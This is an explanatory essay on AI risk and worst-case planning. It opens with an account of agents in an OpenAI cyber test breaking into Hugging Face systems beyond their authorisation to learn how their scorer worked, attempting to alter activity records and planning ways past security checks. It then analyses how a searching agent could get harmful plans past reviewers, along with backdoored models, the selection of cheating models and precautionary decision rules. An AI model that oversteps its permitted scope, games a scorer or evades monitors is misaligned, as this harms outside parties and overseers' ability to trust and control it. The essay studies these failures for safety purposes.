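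Some of the agents organised the others. One that arrived on the second day took over the first agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work. The agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans. METR believes that together they reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have, though it found no sign that they achieved their main aim of deceiving the test's scoring system.

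Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their authorisation. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in.

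Agents rarely showed restraint, but some did. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the email a form of manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to alert anyone.

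OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That label fits the incident's scale better than the agents' conduct, since agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company failed to act on. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

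### What the agents were after

METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The first accounts instead described the break-in as a search for answers. Fortune reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents trying to find solutions.

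METR had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
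| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main reason for each agent, it labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. METR warns that these motives overlap and that it did not inspect the classifications closely. It had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much text for its staff to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

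Even so, separate evidence supports its finding about motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check their records to see how they had obtained it. They later spent much of their effort learning what the scorer would see and trying to alter the records. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

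This looks much more like score-seeking than excessive enthusiasm for the task. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, and a forged record of completing a task would not help an agent that was only trying to do it. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Training thus reinforced cheating that had escaped notice, as Yudkowsky and Soares had argued it would.

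The agents' treatment of one another complicates this explanation. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn something about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that, but many of these agents had concluded they had already lost their chance of passing. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised message board.

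Misconfiguration explains much of where the trouble started. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part. But the impossible tasks did not force agents to break into another company. The agents could have reported that they were stuck, and many had written down that Hugging Face was off limits.

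Neither investigation found a stable goal that the agents would have pursued without the test. However, the agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents often planned ways round automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. An agent with a secret long-term aim would have more reason to worry about people noticing what it was doing. METR adds that its searches could have missed stronger examples of hiding.

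The incident also bears on Bostrom's predictions about instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample wanted generally useful infrastructure or credentials, though they were only trying to pass an exam. Resource-seeking appeared without any grand ambition, much as in the earlier calculation about taking over a second computer. Self-preservation did not appear in the same way. Several agents agreed to experiments they expected to end their runs for good, which an agent with a strong drive to keep operating would have refused.

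This case gives mixed support to the sceptics' argument. Thorstad doubts that training will make agents willing to disempower humanity, and nothing here shows that it has. But he also expected broad training to make misplaced goals rarer, and these agents knowingly harmed an outside company for the sake of a test result, even though they came from some of the most extensively trained models in existence.

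### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers can learn more about why agents overstep by changing one feature of a test at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Observing more violations would not settle the question, because the same break-in can serve any of several motives. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a misaligned agent may comply for its own reasons.

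In one such experiment, suggested by the agents' mistake about the scorer, researchers could rerun the impossible tasks and truthfully tell some agents that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. An agent that wants a high score should submit the flag and stop, while one that is overzealous about the task should keep looking for a genuine way to exploit the flaw. Neither explanation fits well if the agent keeps collecting credentials after it has secured a pass.

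Researchers could also learn more by making every task solvable and stating the limits clearly, and by watching what an agent does with spare time and access after its task is over. The explanations lead to different expectations about how agents would behave in these conditions.

| Explanation | The agent learns that an easy cheat will pass | The task is solvable and the limits are clear | The task is over |
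|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal of its own | Keeps gaining access that serves the goal | Oversteps when this helps the goal | Continues, and does so after unrelated tasks |
| Overzealous pursuit of the task | Keeps looking for a genuine solution | Oversteps less, because a permitted route works | Stops |
| Seeking a higher score | Submits the cheat | Still cheats if cheating is easier | Stops |
| Misconfigured test | Follows whatever the instructions seem to allow | Stays within the limits | Stops |

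OpenAI has tried something close to the change in the third column. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers use, which tell it to stay within bounds. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that the model's behavior depends heavily on the setting. That is easier to explain if the agents were overzealous, score-seeking or badly instructed than if they had a strong goal of their own. But a cautious agent with such a goal might also behave better under instructions that suggest closer supervision, so researchers would need to vary the instructions and the apparent supervision separately.

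The same applies to a model's beliefs about whether its situation is real. Anthropic's blackmail study sorted runs by whether the model itself judged the scenario to be real or a test. A stronger design would keep every target simulated but randomly assign agents to see convincing evidence either that their targets are real or that their targets are simulated. AISI's incident would look more like a misunderstanding if the agents attacked only when they thought nobody could be hurt, but not if they attacked equally often in both groups.

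Outsiders can't run these experiments on the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR's investigators were never able to question it. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. For the July attack, OpenAI would need to reactivate the research model under containment and show investigators which of its behaviours had been rewarded in training.

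## Why researchers plan for the worst case when they are unsure

Neither investigation of the attack on Hugging Face established what the agents would have done in other circumstances, but OpenAI still has to decide what to allow its next agents to do. Many alignment researchers think that developers who are this uncertain should plan for the worst case. Critics sometimes interpret this as a prediction that the worst will happen.

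The AI researcher Mary Phuong separates the question of when people should expect things to go badly from the question of when they should put effort into preparing for bad outcomes, even unlikely ones. A driver can wear a seat belt without expecting to crash. If she puts her chance of crashing on a given trip at one in 100,000, and drivers like her crash about that often, her estimate is well calibrated whether or not she wears the belt. Anthropic has similarly said that it will allow for a pessimistic scenario until evidence rules it out. Someone who confuses the two questions may exaggerate a risk to justify a precaution, or skip a worthwhile precaution because the risk is small.

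### Six answers to "that is far-fetched"

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, collected people's reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could. He thought that researchers often confuse these reasons, and that this shows in how they answer objections. If an engineer warns that an agent might hide a security hole in harmless-looking code, and a colleague calls this far-fetched, the engineer's best reply depends on why she is worried.

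| Reason for considering the worst case | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | It would be a strange accident, but the agent may be searching for exactly this kind of action. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | I don't think it is far-fetched. Let's work out how common the good and bad possibilities are. |
| You want a general solution | Perhaps, but a method that works here will also work in easier cases. |
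| Your effort counts most in this case | It probably won't happen, but this is where my work makes the most difference. |
| Many small risks add up | This one probably won't happen, but there are a hundred others like it. |
| People plan too optimistically | Projects usually go worse than the people planning them expect. |

The engineer's colleague can answer some of these replies with evidence about what agents do. That evidence matters less if the engineer wants a general solution, because she may already agree that the case is unlikely.

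As an example of a small risk, Shlegeris imagined a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and corrupting it. He thought there were probably a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Preventing a single scenario would lower the total by only 0.3 percentage points, so this kind of work is worthwhile mainly when each fix takes little effort or when one measure, such as checking who can alter the data, prevents many scenarios. Small risks also add up in ordinary software. An engineer who replied to Shlegeris had worked at a mortgage company whose product depended on a dozen outside services. If each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all twelve work together only 54% of the time.

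Shlegeris credits the point about optimism to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. It is a reason to adjust an estimate once. A company whose projects usually take twice as long as planned should double its next estimate, but has no reason to double it again.

### When a planner searches for the gap

Suppose human reviewers check an agent's plans and miss 1% of the harmful ones. If the agent proposes a harmful plan by accident, they have a 99% chance of catching it. Now suppose the agent wants to get a harmful plan past them. It can think of 1,000 such plans and predict which ones the reviewers would miss. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they would miss at least one is:

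1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The agent will almost certainly find a plan that works. To reduce its chance of success to 1%, the reviewers could miss only about one harmful plan in 100,000. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that we are probably safe because only a small share of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous. That share matters much less if the AI is looking for a disastrous action than if it acts at random.

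Computer security experts also plan for the worst case, because a lock that resists 99 of 100 picking methods doesn't stop a burglar who knows the hundredth. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares a highly intelligent AI to an attacker who will look for any flaw in a defence and exploit it creatively.

The calculation depends on the plans being different enough. If all 1,000 send money to the same account, reviewers who check that account will catch every one, and having more plans doesn't help the agent. The agent also has to know which plans would pass. If it has no idea, it can only submit one with a 1% chance of success, and the reviewers may switch the agent off if they catch the plan.

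An agent that partly knows which plans reviewers would miss has an intermediate chance of getting one past them. Suppose the reviewers would miss 10 of its 1,000 plans. If the agent correctly picks out 90% of those 10, but also wrongly picks out 10% of the other 990, it ends up with 9 plans that would pass and 99 that would fail. A plan chosen at random from these 108 has about an 8% chance of passing. Developers can therefore gain a lot by making reviews hard to predict and giving agents few chances to try again.

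The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted this kind of knowledge about their test's scorer, but the check they feared did not exist. Their failure shows that an agent can search hard and still misjudge a defence. It offers less reassurance about agents that are more capable or have longer to study a defence.

A search can also turn up rare failures when nobody is trying to cause them. In *Optimization Amplifies*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant considers random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single number has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (The essay gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a number above 4 or below −4.) But the largest of a million such numbers will almost certainly exceed 4. Similarly, a programming agent that tries many solutions and keeps the one with the best test score may end up with a rare program that exploits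 a fault in the tests.

Garrabrant also shows how a strong search can magnify a tiny error in the target. If you draw ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, it will be near 0 about as often as near 1. The same is true for 0.501. But with a million numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. Garrabrant would rely on ordinary scientific evidence to deal with an asteroid or a plague, because neither searches through options. He thinks AI also needs a deeper theoretical understanding, though he calls certainty an impossibly high standard.

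People often try to outwit one another, yet audits, courts and rival firms keep most of them in check without anyone understanding exactly how their minds work. This is a reason to hope that similar checks can work on AI agents while their abilities are close to those of their overseers. Such checks would help less with an agent that could consider far more plans than its overseers could.

### How often training produces a misaligned model

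An agent may search for ways to get past its reviewers, but the process that trained it adjusts a network to improve its score and does not search for dangerous agents. Shlegeris concludes that we should think about the agent and the training process differently, and says he was confusing the two until shortly before he wrote about them.

If half of the models that training might produce are aligned, the developer has about a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, and halving the share of misaligned models would halve the risk. But if a misaligned agent already exists and reviewers close five of its ten ways past them, it can still use one of the others.

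To justify pessimism, researchers have to argue that misaligned models are common among those that pass every test, not just that such a model could exist. If only one in a billion of the models that pass is misaligned, the developer is unlikely to get one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that misaligned models are common because, they claim, training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a reliably aligned one.

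Selection can still make misaligned models more common among those that developers keep. Suppose 1% of the models that training could produce are misaligned. All of these pass the developer's tests by cheating, while only 20% of the others pass honestly. The misaligned share of the models that pass is then:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

The tests have raised the share of cheats almost fivefold, although nobody designed them to do that. OpenAI found that cheating rose while it trained its research model, which suggests that this effect can be large for bad habits in agents. The finding does not show how often training produces an agent with a lasting goal of its own.

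Testing can miss rare failures. If an agent passes 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.03%. At that rate, an agent that took a million actions a day would fail 300 times daily. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that a rare failure can become much more likely when conditions change. His example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests in 2026 would reveal that. Hilton thinks examining a model's internal workings is more promising than sampling its behaviour, though his team's language-model experiments used very small networks of one to four layers.

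### Solving the hardest version of the problem

Cryptographers who invented ways of sending private messages assumed that an eavesdropper could read everything the two sides sent each other, though they did not think somebody was spying on every conversation. A code that is secure against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening, but a code designed on the assumption that nobody is listening may fail as soon as somebody does.

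Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. Someone designing a training method may assume that no tools exist for inspecting a model's internal workings, even if she expects such tools to improve, so that her method won't depend on them. A pessimistic assumption can also be easier to reason about than a realistic one, because she doesn't have to estimate how often each situation occurs.

If researchers assume the worst about everything, the problem they are trying to solve may have no solution. A machine-learning researcher who replied to Shlegeris said that this is usually the case in his field, because no method can learn to predict a world in which any pattern might come next. He expected that the available techniques could not make language models completely robust against adversaries. He thought that researchers could often learn more by testing real models, and that many of their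 findings would carry over to more advanced AI.

One solution is to seek a weaker guarantee that still holds in the worst case. Suppose an enemy chooses each day's weather knowing how a forecaster makes her predictions, but without seeing the random choices she makes that day. She can't guarantee good forecasts, but if she has ten advisers, a standard method guarantees that she will do nearly as well as whichever one turns out to be best. Over 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts, she will make on average at most about 107 more mistakes than that adviser. Another commenter hoped that a similarly modest goal, getting a robot not to murder people deliberately, might be achievable even in the worst case.

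Researchers also have to choose which assumptions to make pessimistic, because a guardrail that must prevent every possible harm will block everything. Engineers have a more manageable problem if the guardrail only has to stop an agent, however clever, from altering its own activity records, since they can store the records on a machine the agent cannot reach.

### Where extra work makes the most difference

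Shlegeris also considers people who care less about which situation is likely than about where their work would help. He imagines that the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, *p*, follows a logistic curve, which depends on how far progress in alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(progress − difficulty)))

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A little extra progress raises the probability of success, *p*, at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good in the middle as at either end.

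Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and people will succeed with 99% probability, and a 10% chance that it is hard and they will succeed with 50% probability. Suppose also that the value of extra work in each case is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. Work that helps only in the easy case then has a value of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.009, while work that helps only in the hard case has a value of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. She should work on the hard case, even though she thinks the easy case is nine times as likely. If she put the probability of the hard case below about 4%, work on the easy case would be more valuable.

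People who expect a catastrophe should look for situations that are better than they expect, where their work might change the outcome, instead of planning for the worst case. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue in which a security expert hears about a company that plans to build trading drones and think about security later. She puts the odds against the project's success at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to about 47%.

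The logistic curve is an assumption, and nobody has data on how research affects the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Other considerations can also outweigh the argument based on it. If everyone else is already working on the 50% case, an extra person may do more good elsewhere, and some work, such as training new researchers, helps in every case.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A developer can be fairly confident that an agent is safe and still have good reason to restrict it. Suppose restricting the agent costs 10, in slower work and staff time, and a misaligned agent would cause a loss of 1,000. The restrictions would prevent 80% of that loss. If *p* is the probability that the agent is misaligned, they are worth having when:

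*p* × 0.8 × 1,000 > 10, or *p* > 1.25%

Suppose a misaligned agent would cause a loss of 1,000 if unrestricted and 200 if restricted, and the restrictions themselves cause a loss of 10. A developer who is 95% sure that the agent is aligned should still restrict it, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 without restrictions and 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20 with them. The restrictions will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, as fire insurance does for most people who buy it. If the probability of misalignment is only 1%, the expected loss is 10 without restrictions and 12 with them, so the restrictions are not worth it.

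Some estimates of the danger are close to the kind of threshold at which restricting an agent becomes worthwhile. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control general AI at about 1.6%, which he presented as a radically low figure. He considers such averages misleading because the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose restrictions cost 10 and avoid a loss of 800 if the agent is misaligned. A developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of misalignment is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 15%. The average is 1.59%, so restricting the agent has a small expected gain of 2.7. If the developer could first find out which probability was right, it would restrict the agent only in the dangerous case, and the expected gain would rise to 0.1 × (0.15 × 800 − 10) = 11. Finding out would therefore be worth up to 8.3, nearly as much as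 the restrictions cost.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people decide "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they know only some of them or none. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for deciding under uncertainty. To see how the rules differ, suppose the developer could also shelve the agent, giving up benefits worth 150 whether or not the agent is aligned.

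| Option | Loss if aligned | Loss if misaligned | Greatest regret | Expected loss at 0.5% | Expected loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unrestricted | 0 | 1,000 | 850 | 5 | 50 |
| Restrict | 10 | 210 | 60 | 11 | 20 |
| Shelve | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same situation. For example, if the agent is misaligned, restricting it leads to a loss of 210 and shelving it leads to a loss of 150, so restricting it has a regret of 60.

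A developer that minimises its expected loss leaves the agent unrestricted if the probability of misalignment is below 1.25%, restricts it between 1.25% and 70%, and shelves it above 70%. A developer that minimises its worst possible loss, a rule usually credited to the mathematician Abraham Wald, always shelves the agent, because the most it can then lose is 150. A developer that minimises its greatest regret always restricts the agent.

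Wald's rule looks reasonable when misalignment is likely, but a developer following it would give up 150 even if the probability were one in a billion. Minimising regret works better here, but it also ignores probability, so a developer would keep the restrictions however much evidence showed they were unnecessary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks all rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible, and argues that any rational person can therefore always assign probabilities.

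The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a compromise for people who trust a range of probabilities but no single figure. Such people would calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the developer thinks the probability lies between 0.1% and 5%, the largest expected losses are 50 without restrictions, 20 with them and 150 for shelving the agent, so it should restrict the agent. If testing then narrows the range to between 0.1% and 1%, these losses become 10, 12 and 150, and it can lift the restrictions. This comes close to what worst-case planning should mean in practice, because developers assume the agent is as dangerous as the evidence allows and relax their precautions when the evidence improves.

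### The precautionary principle

Governments have often faced similar choices over pollution and public health. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents such principles as one proposed way to decide when the stakes are high and important information is missing.

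Bengio and colleagues think that advanced AI calls for the precautionary principle because losing control of it would be extremely severe and nobody can establish how likely that is. They note that biologists have applied the principle to gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities and can make them more dangerous, and that environmental scientists have applied it to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In both fields, an experiment could cause the disaster that researchers want to understand. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to evaluate risks before taking them and to avoid innovating in ways that could be catastrophic. They present Scientist AI as a way to do this without giving up the benefits of AI.

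Alignment researchers also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. Anyone who accepts that figure can justify expensive precautions by comparing expected losses, and doesn't need the precautionary principle, which is meant for unknown probabilities. The principle matters more to people who distrust the surveys but still don't want to treat the risk as zero.

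The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precaution is a legal duty, because the precautionary principle in international law now extends to existential risks and the right to life obliges governments to regulate AI companies before anyone has conclusive evidence of the danger. It also argues that climate change leaves some room for trial and error, but that people may get only one chance to keep control of a machine more intelligent than they are.

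The Rio wording rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify which precaution to take. In the table, the developer could not leave the agent unrestricted merely because misalignment is unproven, but would still have to decide whether to restrict the agent or shelve it. The words "cost-effective" also reintroduce the comparison of costs and benefits that some supporters of the principle hope to avoid.

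### When caution does harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, because regulation creates risks too. For example, an agent that must wait for approval before isolating a computer under attack may let the attack spread. Suppose the restrictions in the earlier example had a 5% chance of causing a loss of 300 by delaying a response. Their expected loss would rise by 15, from 10 to 25, and they would be worthwhile only if the probability of misalignment were above about 3.1%, instead of 1.25%.

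The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry most about policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that such limits would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Fewer outside researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model or found a cheap way to train one.

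The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that precaution is sometimes justified, but argues that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. It gives the example of the American government's attempts to control encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they restricted its export and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although governments could control a physical material, enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, and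 predicts that rivals will catch up with the leading models within months.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that the encryption case went well partly because the feared harm was limited and governments could change course, which they could not do after an irreversible loss of control. The objection is also weaker against a company that restricts its own agents, for instance by denying them internet access during a cyberattack test. This does not concentrate power or limit anyone else's freedom, and the company can quickly undo it.

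Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and better defences against cyberattacks. They call these "no regret" policies, and the reasoning resembles the rule of minimising the greatest regret. They disagree with Bengio and colleagues largely about which possible mistake to guard against. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend spreading access to AI more widely, for example through open models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

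### Very small probabilities and unreliable estimates

Calculations like the developer's can give unreasonable results when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss from a misaligned agent were a trillion instead of 1,000, restrictions costing 10 would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 80 billion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal suffering is enough reason to believe in God. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction, so almost any chance of it would outweigh every other concern.

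When probabilities are this small, the same reasoning can also support leaving an agent unrestricted, because restricting it might have a one in 80 billion chance of stopping it from preventing an equally large disaster. If both figures are guesses, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either option. People who want to restrict agents need evidence that one danger is more likely than the other, and most of them claim that the risk is far above one in a billion. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 0.38%.

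Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policymakers should rely on those figures either. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller ones. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no comparable record and no reliable theory to work from. Their forecasts also vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that were hard to distinguish from zero on a graph.

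A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but under a common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first was better. The same method infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

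These are good reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement, but they do not show that the true risk is low. A reader of the essay replied that someone who distrusts all the estimates cannot also be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That principle is more persuasive for laws than for a company's decision about its own agents, because people outside the company who might be harmed have not agreed to the risk.

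Doubts about an analysis can raise a risk estimate. Suppose a study concludes that an agent has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the study contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 5%. The overall probability is about 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the study's figure. Bostrom made this argument about rare catastrophes in general. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him to show that the final figure must be a guess, because no study can measure the chance of its own errors.

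Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the same passage in support of a more sympathetic conclusion. He observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Many dangers look alarming at first, and he suggests that in about 90% of cases a clearer understanding would make people less worried. Climate scientists can get this understanding from models and historical records, but AI researchers often have only analogies and abstract arguments. Concern about AI may therefore be high mostly because the question is so hard. Garfinkel still thinks this concern can be rational, because nobody can yet rule out that a clearer understanding would make people *more* worried.

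Unreliable estimates are much less of a problem for the smaller decisions developers make every week. Nobody has a record of AI takeovers, but AISI, METR and the companies have begun to record cases of agents leaving their authorised scope. Before its next cyber test, a developer could estimate how many of 1,000 runs will include an unsanctioned action, then count them. A developer that expected 10 and found 50 would have a reason to tighten its restrictions and would know how far to trust its next estimate.

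## How developers' precautionary judgements have turned out

AI companies have planned for the worst case, and some of their judgements can now be checked against later evidence. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, a catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

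Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario it was in, and it warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It therefore decided to act as though it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

This policy is open to many interpretations. Anthropic said that in a near-pessimistic scenario it might put its efforts into safety research and halting AI progress, yet it has kept building more capable models. These positions are consistent only if a company that allows for a bad scenario has to do much less than one that believes it is in one. Companies have since made the policy more specific by tying particular safeguards to particular levels of capability.

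### What "cannot rule out" changes

A capability threshold describes something a dangerous model could do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Tests often fail to show whether a model can do this, so much depends on what the developer does when it is unsure.

Suppose a company considers a claim established when it is 95% confident, and a model has a 30% chance of being over a capability threshold. If the company adds safeguards only after establishing that a model is over the threshold, this model gets none. It gets all of them if the company adds safeguards unless it has established that the model is under the threshold. The two policies differ for every model whose chance of being over the threshold is between 5% and 95%. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability is following the second policy, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that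 the model is safe.

Like fire insurance, many of these precautions will turn out to be unnecessary even if the company's estimates are perfect. Of ten models with a 30% chance of being over the threshold, about seven will be under it. But "cannot rule out" fits any probability above 5%, so if a company uses the phrase without giving a figure, later events can do little to show that it was wrong.

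### Precautions against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not established that it was.

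According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the level of biological capability it calls "High". In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The best evidence on whether models of that period helped novices in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). The models included Claude Opus 4, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

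The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and making a harmless virus.

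Both groups did much worse than anyone had expected.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models seem to have helped more with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

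### What the biology trial can and cannot settle

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Suppose a developer had thought there was a 20% chance that models doubled the odds and an 80% chance that they made no difference. A trial of this size would fail to find an effect 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second. Learning only that it found none should lower the developer's 20% to:

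0.2 × 0.64 / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

The actual counts, with slightly fewer successes among people who had models, would lower it further, to about 9%. Even after that reduction, it could still justify safeguards if the possible harm were severe and the safeguards imposed little burden.

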